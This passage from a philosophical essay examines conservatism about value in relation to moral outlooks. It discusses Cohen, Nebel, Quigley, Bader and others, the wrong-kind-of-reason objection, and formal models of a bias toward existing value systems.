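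The principle combines the two. If a thing has status-value and would be better off surviving, that benefit to the thing is our reason to keep it, even if something no less worth caring about could replace it. This is the explanation that existential conservatism lacked. When a friend dies, we regret it for his sake, because dying was bad for him, and making a new friend doesn't change that.

It also explains why we need not treat a possible replacement as equal to an existing thing. Many philosophers hold that it cannot be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist, since if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Nebel applies this to everything that has a good, and concludes that we can preserve such a thing for its sake but can't create it for its sake. He argues that death can still be bad for someone, even though she no longer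 exists, because it makes her life as a whole worse than a longer one would have been. A friendship, on his view, can likewise be better for lasting longer.

Several of the earlier difficulties become easier to handle. Washing away a chalk drawing before the artist meant it to fade may be bad for the drawing, but lasting forever need not be good for it. We may exchange a pleasant sensation for a better one, because it is worth wanting for the sake of the person who feels it, not for the sensation's own sake. When something has been lost and replaced, Nebel allows that there may be some reason to restore the original and some reason to keep its successor. Quigley objects that this leaves us with no particular loyalty to the original when the two are equally valuable. But outsiders are not a problem, because a thing's loss can be bad for it even if nobody values or knows it.

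### Whether anything can be good for a value system

Suppose the mountain people calmly take up another outlook and live just as well by it. On Nebel's principle, there was a reason against the change only if the change was bad for the old outlook. Nebel mentions several theories about which things have a good of their own and prefers the more inclusive ones, but doesn't insist on any.

On the narrowest theory, only people and other creatures that can feel have a good, so value systems do not. The philosopher Richard Kraut's theory includes plants, for which water and sunlight are good because they promote health. When people call a tradition healthy or dying, they usually just mean that many people, or few, still follow it with conviction. We might say instead that whatever helps an artefact or an activity achieve its purpose is good for it. This suits a legal code better than a morality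 that nobody designed. And if the purpose of the mountain people's outlook is to get strangers fed, that purpose is important because being fed is good for the strangers.

Judith Jarvis Thomson held that even a stone can have a good, and that the good of an inanimate object that is not an artefact depends on what human beings want. If we extended this to value systems, it would be hard to see how ending could be bad for a value system that everybody had stopped wanting.

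Ordinary speech gives more support to the idea that things can be good or bad for a value system. Nebel thinks it plausible, even without a theory, that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, even though a friendship, like a value system, cannot feel anything. Historians sometimes say that persecution was good for a religion although it was terrible for the believers, which suggests that we can distinguish what is good for a religion from what is good for its believers. But they probably mean only that persecution helped the religion spread and survive, and things can be good for a chain letter in that sense too. Saying that survival is good for a value system would then mean only that survival helps it survive, which gives no one a reason to want it to survive.

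A defender needs to say what it means for an outlook to fare well or badly, apart from how long it lasts. Perhaps it fares well when its holders understand it and extend it sensibly to new cases, and badly when they reduce it to slogans. Object-affecting conservatism would then favour reforming an outlook over replacing it, because an outlook that no longer exists cannot benefit from anything. If the mountain people's outlook became wiser when they stopped despising inhospitable neighbours, the change would be good for that outlook.

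This is the best version of the proposal, but it is still doubtful. We can agree that an outlook is worse when it consists of slogans without agreeing that this is worse *for the outlook*. It more obviously harms the people who live by the slogans and those who have to deal with these people. If it harms no one else, value systems are more like pleasures than like friends, since they are worth wanting for the sake of the people who have them. Of the three reasons, Nebel's principle best explains why we should preserve an existing thing, but it is also the least certain to apply to a value system.

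### The cost of breaking an attachment

Quigley returns to people's attachments but makes the conditions for them easier to meet. He replaces acquaintance with *familiarity*, which comes in degrees, grows with regular engagement, and can outlast the thing itself. You remain familiar with your childhood home even when it no longer exists. Breaking an attachment is painful, and Quigley counts that pain as a harm to weigh along with other considerations.

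The familiarity account fits value systems well. Quigley compares familiarity to a habit or skill, through which we become sensitive to a thing's particular qualities and come to rely on its place in our lives. People know their moral outlook in much the same way. A villager who moves to the city may see that its manners are as considerate as her own and still miss the forms of consideration she knows how to recognize. The account also explains why the pull of a recently lost outlook is strong at first and weakens as people get used to the new one, regardless of when the last grandparent who held the old outlook died.

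Quigley does not require the thing to be good, or even to exist yet. Someone who has spent years designing her dream house has a claim to that house over a slightly better one she has never thought about, though neither exists yet. The reformer with her thirty-year-old ideal could make a similar claim. People can also become attached to bad arrangements through no fault of their own. Quigley's example is the suburban housing estate, which may once have been compatible with justice but no longer is, partly because of what we now know about the climate. An elderly man whose kind parents taught him that children must never question adults is in the same position. Giving up that belief would be a loss to him, which is a reason to be patient with him but hardly a reason to teach the belief to his grandchildren.

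Even if attachments have serious drawbacks, Quigley thinks we have a reason not to train ourselves out of forming them. He draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given, which he interprets in terms of contentment. People who are always looking for something better tend to be unhappy, even if they often find it. We could model a moderate bias as a multiplier, so that a person treats familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they are. If her present outlook were worth 100, she would change it only for one worth more than 120, whereas an outsider with no attachment would prefer anything above 100. Alternatively, the bias could make her slower to consider changing at all, so that she reconsiders only when something has gone badly enough. The second model seems closer to how people treat their morality, since hardly anyone calculates and compares the value of whole outlooks.

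Quigley considers whether we should also be conservative about the disposition to keep what we have, since it is itself part of a person's value system. He thinks this goes too far. He defends the disposition because it makes lives go better, and if it didn't, he would have no other reason to keep it. His account therefore replaces premise 1 rather than defending it. On his view, a thing's existence counts in its favour only through people's attachments and the good that comes of having them, and he sees no conflict between this view and maximizing value.

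### Gratitude for an inheritance

McPherson, who counts moral precepts among the things we inherit, thinks we should first look for what is good in the world as it is and be thankful for it, and only then work out what to improve. Edmund Burke observed that people who are always finding fault make poor reformers, because they have no patterns of anything good in their minds.

McPherson's main reason for this attitude, however, concerns whether life is worthwhile in the face of evil and suffering, not whether the attitude leads to better reforms. Someone who sees good only in an ideal future or a past golden age will be disappointed by the actual world and may despair of it, while someone who appreciates what is already here can feel at home. McPherson warns against trying to restore a golden age, and would presumably tell a people who had lost their old morality to start with what is good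 in the one they have.

Appreciation is a limited reason to keep a value system. It is selective, since McPherson also wants us to reject what is evil in our inheritance. We can also appreciate something and still give it up, as when you are grateful for the house your grandmother left you but sell it anyway. When McPherson calls a beloved person or a way of life irreplaceable, he relies on Cohen's idea of particular value, so he faces the difficulties of existential conservatism again.

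Many inherited outlooks also discourage contentment with the world as it is. Cohen held that inequalities due to sheer luck are unjust, and McPherson objects that this belief encourages a constant resentment of the given, at odds with Cohen's conservatism. But according to the philosopher Roger Scruton, whom McPherson quotes, Cohen grew up among believing communists in Montreal. He inherited the outlook that set him against so much of the given world, so anyone who appreciates inherited moral precepts has to make room for inherited discontent too.

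### What each view can protect

None of the five views gives anyone a reason to protect a timeless standard, which cannot end. They differ over the other things that "values" can mean: people's acceptance of standards, their shared practices, and created abstract objects such as a particular people's moral code.

| View | Which "values" it can protect | Who has a reason to preserve them |
|---|---|---|
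| Existential conservatism (Cohen) | Acceptance, practices or a created code, if they exist and are finally valuable | Everyone |
| Attitudinal conservatism (Scheffler) | Acceptance, practices or a created code, if they are worth valuing and people value them as well as what they are about | Those who value them; others only out of concern for those people |
| Object-affecting conservatism (Nebel) | Practices or a created code, if they are worth caring about for their own sake and survival is good for them | Everyone |
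| Attachment view (Quigley) | Acceptance and practices that are familiar to people, whether good or bad, and a code they know well | Those attached to them; others because breaking the attachment would do harm |
| Appreciation of the given (McPherson) | Whatever is good in inherited precepts and practices | Chiefly those who have inherited them |

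## Whether a moral outlook can be kept for any reason except that it is right

A moral outlook is partly a set of beliefs about how people ought to live, so people can agree with it, doubt it, or come to think it mistaken. This creates a problem for conserving it that does not arise for cathedrals, statues or colleges. If someone asks the mountain people why they put hospitality above nearly everything else, the questioner wants to know whether strangers really have such a strong claim on them. If they reply that it is a fine old way of living and that it is theirs, they do not seem to have answered that question.

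### The wrong kind of reason

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To hold a moral outlook is partly to believe that it is correct.
2. A good reason to believe something must bear on whether it is true.
3. The fact that an outlook exists does not bear on whether it is correct.
4. So the fact that an outlook exists is not a good reason to go on holding it.

Philosophers call a consideration of this sort a *wrong kind of reason*. Suppose a billionaire offers you a million pounds to believe that the number of stars is even. The offer gives you a good reason to want to believe it, and perhaps to visit a hypnotist who could make you do so, but it doesn't help you work out whether the number is even.

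Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. The theory had merits, since it treated burning, rusting and breathing as versions of one process. Then Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things combine with oxygen from the air. A museum has good reason to keep the old treatises and apparatus, and a historian might think the theory valuable for its own sake, as an achievement. But a chemist who kept believing in phlogiston because it was a fine old theory would confuse a reason to admire the theory with a reason to think it true. According to the objector, anyone who keeps a moral outlook because it is an existing valuable thing makes the same mistake.

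The conservative can reply that her thesis is about conserving an outlook, and that people can conserve what they do not believe. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, gives the example of Edmund Burke, a Christian who defended the religions and customs of Hindus and Muslims when Parliament impeached Warren Hastings over his government of India. Burke's reasons for wanting Indians to keep their outlooks were not reasons for him to adopt them. The reply is fair, but it works only for some of the people involved. If a value system exists only while somebody holds it, conserving one requires believers. If everyone kept the outlook merely as a valuable old thing, nobody would believe it, and there would be no outlook left to conserve. Parents who thought their outlook admirable but false could keep it going only by teaching their children things they did not believe.

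The objection is weaker against customs than against beliefs, because there are many kinds of good reason for doing something. Scheffler lists seven reasons for following a tradition in the passages that God and the Good Life's *Scheffler* reprints for students. One is that it saves people the trouble of deciding everything afresh, and another is loyalty to particular people who cared about the tradition. If a woman's late father always fasted on a certain day, that is a good reason for her to fast then too, but not a reason to believe that God commanded the fast. Scheffler also compares traditions to libraries, cathedrals and museums, which people value as stores of knowledge and achievement. The comparison supports the objector's case as well as the conservative's, since people can value a library highly without believing everything in its books.

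### What long survival shows

Burke would have rejected premise 3. He thought each person's stock of reason is small, and we do better to draw on what whole nations have learned over the centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, his followers credit old customs with a "latent wisdom" that nobody could fully put into words, and respect duties whose original reasons everyone has forgotten. If they are right, an outlook's long survival is some evidence that it is correct.

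O'Hara restates the argument from limited knowledge in modern form, using two principles. According to his knowledge principle, societies are so complex, and change so constantly, that our data and theories about them are highly uncertain. This uncertainty alone would not favour caution, since someone who does not know what a reform will do may decide to try it and see. So O'Hara adds a change principle, according to which people typically undervalue the current state of society and nobody can fully foresee what an innovation will do. It may destroy something useful or fail to achieve its aim. He concludes that reformers should bear the burden of proof and proceed by small steps, reversible where possible, evaluating each before taking the next.

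Uncertainty is a sensible reason to be slow to give up a moral outlook, but acting on it is not conservatism about value, because in Cohen's case of the two statues we know that the new one would be finer. The political theorist Martin Beckstein has proposed a test for distinguishing them. If a person who resisted change under uncertainty is just as reluctant once conditions are much more favourable, uncertainty cannot have been her only reason. O'Hara replies that uncertainty about society is permanent, so the favourable conditions will never arise. He may be right, but we can still ask which reasons would remain if they did arise.

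Suppose the mountain people's outlook is worth 100, and a proposed replacement has a 60% chance of being worth 120 and a 40% chance of being worth 50. On average the replacement is worth 92 (0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 50), so even people who care only about getting the most value should keep the old outlook. If they then learn that the replacement is worth 120, that reason disappears. Cohen's reason remains, although a gain of 20 may outweigh it. O'Hara could accept all this, because he denies that his conservative has any bias towards the status quo. In his view, she values it correctly and other people undervalue it.

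O'Hara gives the example of a man who wants to preserve the anarchist commune he lives in. If he wants this because he thinks the anarchist writer Peter Kropotkin was right, he is an anarchist who keeps the outlook because he believes it. If he merely thinks that the commune works well enough and that change could destroy much of value, he is a conservative, and O'Hara remarks that some people would no longer call him an anarchist. We can add a follower of Cohen, who wants to keep the commune's outlook as the particular valuable thing it is. The objector can ask both the cautious man and Cohen's follower whether they still hold the outlook they want to keep.

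The survival of a moral outlook is limited evidence that it is right, because an outlook can also last by helping a people to win wars, or because the people it harms have no say. Slavery lasted for thousands of years. Contradictory outlooks can also be equally old. O'Hara argues in *What Conservatives Value* that conservatives share no fixed set of values and typically inherit theirs from their culture. The argument from limited knowledge would then imply that two neighbouring peoples should keep outlooks that cannot both be correct. That may be good advice for each, but it has little to do with which outlook is right. Burns (2020), in *Conservatism*, complains that conservatives have never adequately defended the claim that traditions help people to learn what they ought to do. Survival is better evidence for a rule about sharing water in a drought, because people with a bad rule would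 soon have found out.

### Values that are optional

Herodotus tells a story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks how much money they would want to eat their dead fathers' bodies. They said nothing would make them do it. He then asked some Indians, whose custom was to eat their dead, how much they would want to burn them, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. Perhaps everyone ought to honour dead parents, but there is more than one acceptable way to do so. We can call a value *required* if anyone who gives it no weight is making a mistake, and *optional* if people may reasonably live by it or not.

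Neither Nebel, who does not value opera, nor an opera lover is making a mistake. Similarly, one people may center its life on hospitality and another on learning, and both may live well. To hold such an outlook, a person needs to believe only that it is a good way to live, and she can still believe that after discovering other good ways. She can then keep her outlook because it already exists and is worth keeping, without pretending that this makes it more correct than the others. People treat their friends the same way. You have to think that your friend is worth having, but you need not think that he is better than everyone else's, and your years together are a perfectly good reason to stick with him.

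This is a good reply, and it leaves Cohen's reason in place. But it covers only the optional part of an outlook, and people often do not regard their values as optional. Herodotus's Greeks thought that eating the dead was an abomination, so they did not see cremation as one good custom among several. If they had accepted that the Indians were also honouring their fathers, they could have kept cremation, but they would have given up a moral belief. A Catholic who comes to see her church's commandments as one good way of life among many has likewise changed her outlook a good deal, even if she still goes to Mass every Sunday. A conservative who relies on optional values can therefore defend a people's way of life, but often not their conviction that everyone else should live that way.

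### If moral standards depend on us

The objection assumes that people can hold a moral outlook and be wrong. Some views in *metaethics*, the study of what moral judgments are and what could make them true, limit how far this is possible. On a simple relativist view, a moral standard is correct for a people if they accept it. The mountain people's outlook is then right for them because they hold it, and premise 3 is false.

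Simple relativism would clear the mountain people of believing something for a bad reason, but it would give them no reason to go on believing it, because any outlook they took up would become right for them. Sweden's traffic rules were similar. Until September 1967, Swedes drove on the left, and it was correct for them to do so because that was the rule they all followed. Then the government changed the rule, and it became correct to drive on the right. The correctness of the old rule had given nobody a reason to keep it, since the new one would be just as correct once people followed it.

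On a more careful view, the correct standards for a people are those they would accept after thinking hard and learning all the relevant facts. This view is more plausible because it allows for mistakes, but that means the outlook people have may again differ from the one they should have. Expressivists hold that to call something wrong is to express an attitude such as disapproval, not to report a fact. Most of them add that cruelty would still be wrong even if everybody came to approve of it. Someone who says this disapproves of cruelty even in a world where everyone enjoys it, so she will not think that an outlook becomes any better because people hold it. Error theorists think that all moral claims are false. In their view, the mountain people's outlook is false, but so is any moral outlook that might replace it. An error theorist could still keep up hospitality as a useful fiction, without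 believing in it.

Bringing "ours" and "right" closer together can also lead to relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relativistic conservatism on which people should make small improvements to whatever system works well in their country, even if it is feudalism or fascism. Burke's followers need not accept this, because they mostly agree that justice and freedom are important and doubt only that anyone can work out from general principles how to achieve them.

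### Understanding without belief

A historian of ancient Greece can explain why the Greeks thought a killer polluted his city, and can make a good guess at what a pious Athenian would have said about a case that no surviving text discusses. She doesn't have to believe in pollution to do this. People could keep an understanding of their own outlook in the same way after they stopped believing it.

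Scholars who study an outlook without holding it would keep more of it than a library does. The skill of applying an outlook to new cases is one of the parts most likely to have final value, and a good scholar may have much of that skill. An expert on Roman law can decide an imaginary dispute by Roman rules, perhaps better than most Romans could, but she does not settle her own disputes that way. Scholars also have less need than believers to notice where an old standard no longer fits, and they depend on what believers happened to write down. If a value system exists only while somebody holds it, these scholars have not conserved it, just as historians of chemistry have not conserved the belief in phlogiston.

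A people that gives up an outlook may be making a mistake, and if so its descendants will need someone who can explain what the outlook was and why anyone believed it. This is a good reason to train scholars who understand the outlook, as well as to store books about it. The reason comes from the argument from limited knowledge, and it does not require anyone to believe something merely because it is old.

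### Outlooks that contain injustice

Cohen wrote that he had held strongly conservative opinions for decades, but on matters other than justice. He distinguished this "small-c" conservatism from political conservatism, which he thought was committed to conserving injustice. He exempted justice partly because his thesis is about valuable things, and injustice is not valuable. This reason does not cover valuable things that are also unjust. For these, McPherson reports, Cohen suggested that someone can be both an egalitarian and a conservative by giving justice lexical priority. This means that other values count only where justice leaves the matter open.

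Cohen was not sure he was so uncompromising himself. In a remark that McPherson quotes, he doubted whether people should wish that the splendid things they have inherited had never been made, even where making them involved gross injustice. His doubt is reasonable, but it gives little support to keeping an unjust moral outlook. Tourists can visit a palace that serfs built without exploiting any serfs, but people who preserve the belief that serfs must obey their masters are preserving part of the injustice itself.

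Bader asks whether someone with a bias in favour of existing good things should also have a bias against existing bad ones, and points out that this could lead to disaster. Suppose an existing morality is worth −10, and the bias makes us treat it as worth −12. We would then replace it with one worth −11. Once the new morality exists, we treat it as worth −13, so we replace it with one worth −12. After twenty replacements, each of which looked like an improvement, we would have a morality worth −30. A conservative should therefore say that the badness of a bad outlook is reason enough to get rid of it, and that its existence adds no further reason. But then, as Bader says, the conservative has to explain why existence matters only for good things.

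Nebel's object-affecting conservatism protects only things that have status-value, meaning that they are worth caring about for their own sake. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, and its preservation might well be good for it. But the Party is not worth caring about for its own sake, so we have no reason to want things to go well for it or to save it. Our reason to keep a good thing comes from concern for that thing. The absence of such concern is not a reason to destroy anything, so the view implies no matching bias against bad things.

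However, the verdict on the Nazi Party rests on a moral judgment that a committed Nazi would not have shared. Before applying Nebel's principle or Cohen's to a moral outlook, we likewise have to judge whether it is good enough to be worth keeping, and we can do so only by moral standards we believe to be correct. So a reason to keep an outlook can differ from the reasons for thinking it right, but nobody can tell that such a reason exists without first judging that the outlook is not badly wrong.

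### An honour culture

Many outlooks are neither as admirable as the mountain people's nor as bad as the Nazis'. Imagine a herding people who live on a dry plain, far from any police. A man's honour depends on his courage in defending his household and flocks, and on how he treats guests, whom he will protect with his life even if they turn out to be his enemies. It also depends on the obedience of his wife and daughters. Fathers decide whom their daughters will marry. Women cook for guests but may not sit with them, and if a woman runs away with a man she chose herself, her brothers may kill her.

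A reformer might want to keep the courage and the hospitality but end the subordination of women. The hospitality now depends on women's work, but the men could learn to cook. They would then find guests more of a burden, and some might stop inviting them. But a host who now seems generous is partly giving away other people's labour, and a woman who has no choice about feeding a guest has little chance to be generous at all. If she were free to turn him away and fed him anyway, she would be the one showing hospitality. The hospitality can survive without the subordination and would be better for it.

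Courage can probably survive too. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre held that people acquire virtues by taking part in practices. As a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes the idea, nobody becomes excellent at a practice without acquiring virtues such as patience, perseverance and honesty along with the necessary techniques. A herder learns courage by guarding the flocks at night and standing up to raiders, and having authority over his sister makes him no better at either. She could learn courage in the same way if her family let her.

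The idea of honour is harder to separate from the subordination. Among the herders, a man loses honour if his daughter elopes, just as he does if he runs from a fight, and the fear of losing it helps keep men brave. If his daughter's choices no longer affected his honour, the herders might still be brave and hospitable, but the idea that connected their virtues would have changed. Since the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, something good in the old outlook might be lost even if every good part survived.

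The herders could also change their idea of honour by arguing from standards they already accept. They think it shameful to harm a guest who is at their mercy. A woman might argue that it is just as shameful to beat a wife who is at her husband's mercy, and that brothers who kill an unarmed sister are cowards. If the others came to agree, they would still have a code of honour, learned from their own parents and from one another.

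Suppose instead that the men would rather give up courage and hospitality than their authority. If justice has priority, the subordination must end anyway. A conservative could say that the whole outlook was finally valuable and that justice outweighed the reason to keep it. It seems better to say that only the courage and hospitality were finally valuable, because then nobody has to regret the loss of the men's authority for its own sake. The harm Quigley sees in breaking an attachment is a reason to be considerate towards old men who have known nothing else, but they cannot expect their daughters to go on obeying them.

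The argument from limited knowledge may not always favour going slowly, since O'Hara allows that change is less risky where the existing state of affairs is very bad, and gives Syria in 2016 as an example. How bad the herders' present arrangements are depends on whom one asks. A respected elder has a great deal to lose from a hasty reform and will want small, reversible steps. A girl whose father means to marry her off in the spring has much less to lose from haste, and a reform that takes ten years will come too late for her.

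## Comparing a value system with its replacement

When neither of two outlooks is badly wrong, people who want to keep the one they have still need to know how much better the other would have to be before they should adopt it. Cohen declined to give a figure. We can assume one to work out what a bias like his implies, but some of the implications are odd whatever figure we assume.

### How the bias works

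Bader states the bias as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of a possible replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing has because it exists. The replacement should go ahead only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose a people's present outlook (*x*) is worth 100, and every existing outlook gets a bias of 15. Two other outlooks are possible, *y* (worth 110) and *z* (worth 120).

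- Moving from *x* to *z* gains 20, which is more than 15, so the move is justified.
- Moving from *x* to *y* gains only 10, so it is not.
- Moving from *y* to *z* also gains only 10, so people who already hold *y* should keep it.

People who hold *x* and can choose either *y* or *z* should therefore choose *z*. If they choose *y*, they make a mistake, but Bader points out that once they have made it there is nothing to correct, because *y* is now an existing valuable thing with a bias of 15 in its favour.

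The result also depends on what happens first. Imagine two valleys where people start with *x*. In the first, they hear about *y* and rightly reject it, then later hear about *z* and adopt it. In the second, a ruler imposes *y*, and when people later hear about *z*, they rightly reject it. The same outlooks were available in both valleys, but the first ends up with 120 and the second with 110. A reformer who expects *z* to arrive soon would therefore have a good reason to oppose *y*, even though *y* is an improvement on *x*.

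The only danger of the bias is that people stop changing their outlook too soon. They never return to an outlook they have left, because every justified move raises the value of what they have.

### Dreading a change and being glad of it

A conservative cannot avoid the trap by giving *y* no protection, because Cohen's reason for protecting *x*, that it exists and is valuable, also applies to *y* in the second valley. Nor can she count *y*'s protection in advance, because she would then compare 100 + 15 with 110 + 15, the two biases would cancel out, and she would always prefer the better outlook.

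So she has to leave out *y*'s bias when she decides and include it afterwards. Beforehand, she should dread the change because it would replace 115 with 110, but afterwards she should be glad of it because it replaced 115 with 125. Bader considers the reply that *y*'s extra value doesn't count beforehand because it depends on her choice. That may explain why she leaves it out while deciding, but not why she should ignore it later, when *y* exists.

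Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, discusses a way to defend such changes of mind as reasonable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that people's preferences depend on a *reference point*, which is usually what they already have. Someone can therefore prefer *x* to *y* while she has *x*, and *y* to *x* once she has *y*, without holding contradictory preferences at the same time. When a people's outlook changes, often some individuals dread the change and others, such as their grandchildren, are glad of it. Both may be responding correctly to what they have.

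We sometimes want people to respond this way. A doctor might advise a couple to wait a month before conceiving so that their child will be healthier. If they don't wait and have a slightly less healthy child, they need not wish they had had a different one once they know her. Nebel is inclined to agree with the philosopher Robert Adams that we may reasonably be glad of our actual partners and children, even if things would have gone better with others. It is much less attractive to take the same attitude to an outlook that a ruler imposed last year.

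The conservative can do better by letting the bias grow over time. Suppose it starts at zero and increases by half a point a year until it reaches 15. In the second valley, moving from *y* to *z* would then be justified for the first twenty years, because the gain of 10 would still exceed the bias. This fits Quigley's idea that people become attached to things through familiarity, and the case of the newly finished statue of Eve, which seems to have less claim to be kept than the *David*. The order of events still matters, but people have twenty years to correct a mistake.

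### How large a bias, and for how many things

Bader also asks how the size of the bias depends on the value of the thing. Suppose we can save either one outlook worth 100 or three outlooks worth 30 each. Without bias, we should save the one, since the three are worth only 90 together. If the bias adds a fixed 15 to the value of each existing thing, the one counts for 115 and the three for 135, so we should save the three.

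If instead the bias rises faster than value, it favours saving a few excellent things. Suppose the bias is *x*²/500, where *x* is an outlook's value. An outlook worth 100 then gets a bias of 20, and one worth 52 gets about 5.4. Two outlooks worth 52 each are worth 104 together, but adding the bias brings the pair to about 115 and the single outlook worth 100 to 120.

A collector could use either rule because statues are easy to count, but value systems are not. A fixed bias gives the mountain people's religious, family and political values 15 points if they make up one system and 45 if they make up three, even though the values are the same. As with cultures, the number of systems may depend on what interests the person counting.

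A proportional bias avoids this problem. A 15% bias gives an outlook worth 100 an extra 15 points. If we divide the outlook into parts worth 50, 30 and 20, the parts get 7.5, 4.5 and 3, which also total 15. The totals match only if the parts' values add up to the value of the whole, and they may not. Still, a conservative about value systems has good reason to prefer a proportional bias, while a conservative about statues doesn't need one.

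### Extra value or respect

So far we have treated a thing's existence as adding to its value. Bader contrasts this with a reading on which existence adds no value, but we respond properly to the value a thing has only if we are biased in favour of keeping it. Cohen often sounds as if he means the second, for instance when he objects to treating valuable things as mere means. Bader nevertheless thinks Cohen was committed to the first, because Cohen wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism. Cohen also wanted it to require people to preserve valuable things as well as refrain from destroying them, even when that means choosing which of several to save.

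Bader doubts that a bonus can answer Cohen's complaint that other theories treat valuable things as dispensable containers for value. Even with the bonus, enough value elsewhere could still justify giving the thing up. Bader suggests that existing things instead have a *status* that people ought to respect. Alternatively, or in addition, value may not exist apart from the particular things that have it.

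Appealing to respect also avoids the matching bias against existing bad things. Bader warned that this bias could lead a people to replace one bad morality with a slightly worse one, again and again. Someone who doesn't respect the duelling code doesn't thereby have a reason to replace it with a worse one. Nebel's notion of status-value is one way to develop this idea.

The trap in the second valley remains, since *y* has the same status as *x* once it exists. But respect avoids the odd result that *y*'s bonus later offsets the loss of *x*. The drawback is that a status is not a quantity. The people in the first valley can infer from it that giving up *x* is serious, but not whether a gain of 20 justifies it.

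### When each outlook supplies the scale

The formula takes the values of *x* and *y* as given. This does little harm when comparing statues, because a statue is not a standard for judging other statues. But a value system is partly a view about what is valuable, so people normally use the one they hold to judge its rivals. The following analysis of this difficulty is original and does not come from Cohen, Bader or Nebel.

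Suppose people who hold outlook A judge by A's standards and score A at 100 and B at 80, while people who hold B judge by B's standards and score B at 100 and A at 70. Each group rejects the other's outlook without needing a bias to do so, and a bias of 15 would only widen the gap. The mountain people would refuse to give up hospitality for their neighbours' love of learning because they think hospitality matters more.

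We cannot settle the matter by averaging the scores, because nothing makes a point on one people's scale equal to a point on the other's. The average is now higher for B, at 90, than for A, at 85. If A's holders had marked everything out of 200, they would have expressed the same opinion by giving A 200 and B 160. The averages would then be 135 for A and 130 for B, putting A ahead.

Conservatism makes a difference only if the people who hold an outlook accept that another is at least as good. The table shows the results if each people assigns its own outlook a value of 100 and the bias is 15.

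| A's holders score B | B's holders score A | Without a bias | With a bias of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | Both keep what they have | The same |
| 110 | 70 | A's holders adopt B | Both keep what they have |
| 120 | 70 | A's holders adopt B | A's holders adopt B |
| 110 | 110 | Each adopts the other's outlook, then wants the old one back | Both keep what they have |

The last row is perhaps the best argument for the bias. Some people admire whatever way of life they don't have. A convert may leave a strict religious community because freedom looks better from inside it, then find that the strict life looks better from outside. Without the bias, she could spend her life moving back and forth. The bias prevents this cycle, which comes from using two scales, and it cannot cause cycles when everyone uses a single scale.

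Some outlooks also include their own continuation as a value. If the mountain people think they owe it to their ancestors to keep up the old ways, the 100 points they give their outlook may already include something for its age. In that case, adding another 15 because it exists would count the same consideration twice. For such a people, Cohen's thesis may already be one of their values rather than an outside reason to keep them.

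### How people could grant that another outlook is better

One way to compare a value system with its replacement is by the standards of the people who already hold it. Suppose the mountain people believe that a host should never make a guest feel like a burden. When they visit the lake people, they notice that nobody mentions how little bread is left. By the mountain people's own standard, the lake people are better hosts. Most outlooks contain standards like this, such as honesty or humility, that strangers can meet better than the people who hold them.

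The mountain people would usually respond by copying the lake people's manners, which would improve their own outlook without replacing it. Conservatism makes a difference only when they can't adopt the improvement without the rest of the lake people's outlook. Perhaps the lake people are relaxed hosts because they don't think hospitality is very important, so nobody there is ashamed of a poor supper. The mountain people could then envy that ease and still be unwilling to care less about hospitality to get it.

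If the lake people's outlook were far better by the mountain people's own standards, it would be strange for the mountain people to keep their outlook out of loyalty, since they would have to ignore those standards to do so.

One could also compare the two outlooks by a standard that both peoples share. Both want children to survive the winter, and if more children survive by the lake, the mountain people can admit it without giving up anything they believe. But a shared standard usually covers only part of an outlook. Suppose the mountain people give themselves 50 points for matters that both peoples care about and 50 for everything else. They might give the lake people 65 for the shared matters and only 15 for the rest. They would then grant that the lake people do better by every standard they share, but still score them 80 overall, against 100 for themselves.

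The shared standard can decide the comparison if the mountain people regard everything else as optional. They might then give both peoples 50 for the rest, which would bring the lake people's total to 115. This is the most favourable case for the bias, because people can keep optional values without thinking that they are the only correct ones. A gain of exactly 15 would not quite be enough to overcome the bias.

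The last possibility is that objective truths about what is valuable determine each outlook's score, regardless of who holds it. An outsider who knew these scores could easily apply Bader's formula, but people who hold A would have more difficulty. If they become convinced that B is right about how to treat strangers and A is wrong, they no longer hold that part of A, and the bias would protect a belief they have given up.

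They could accept in a more distant way that B is better. A modest person may think it very likely that some outlook is better than hers, but unless she knows which one, she has nothing to change to. She might also take somebody's word that a particular outlook is better, as a teenager may believe that she will care about better things at forty but be unable to care about them now.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar takes such a position seriously in the debate about human enhancement. According to Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, Agar thinks we should avoid certain radical enhancements partly because they would change our evaluative outlooks and cut us off from what we now value, even if they would give us new, objectively better sources of value. Davies notes the parallel with Cohen but doubts that our outlooks would change as drastically as Agar predicts. Agar's argument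 assumes that people can believe a new source of value is better without feeling its attraction. That is possible, but people who come to admire another way of life usually do feel its attraction.

### Whose point of view to use

Nebel raises the related question of whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. To live the first life, he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy than he has now. He is inclined to think that his present attitudes can legitimately affect the answer. A point of view that left them out might be so foreign to him that it had no bearing on what he should want for himself.

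If that is right, the mountain people do nothing wrong by judging the lake people's outlook by their own standards. But people's present attitudes may result from having had no choice. The economist Amartya Sen gave the examples of a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who adjust their wishes to what they can get. Nebel answers that domination is by its nature bad for the housewife, so her preference for it does not make it good for her. A herder's daughter who gives her people's outlook the highest score because she has never been allowed to want anything else is in the same position. We can discount her score only by using a standard that does not depend on her attitudes.

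Nebel also suggests a reason for comparing every option with the status quo. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, so one option could be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If so, there may be no ranking of all the options from best to worst. Nebel tentatively proposes that we could still ask how much better or worse each option is than the status quo, and choose the one that improves on it most. For value systems, this would be a modest justification for starting from the outlook one holds, without giving that outlook extra weight in the comparison.

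### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Many people would explain Cohen's intuitions more simply as *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer something because it is the existing state of affairs. Psychologists have found this bias in many kinds of choice. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that because we know people have this irrational tendency, we should be suspicious of a theory that so closely matches it.

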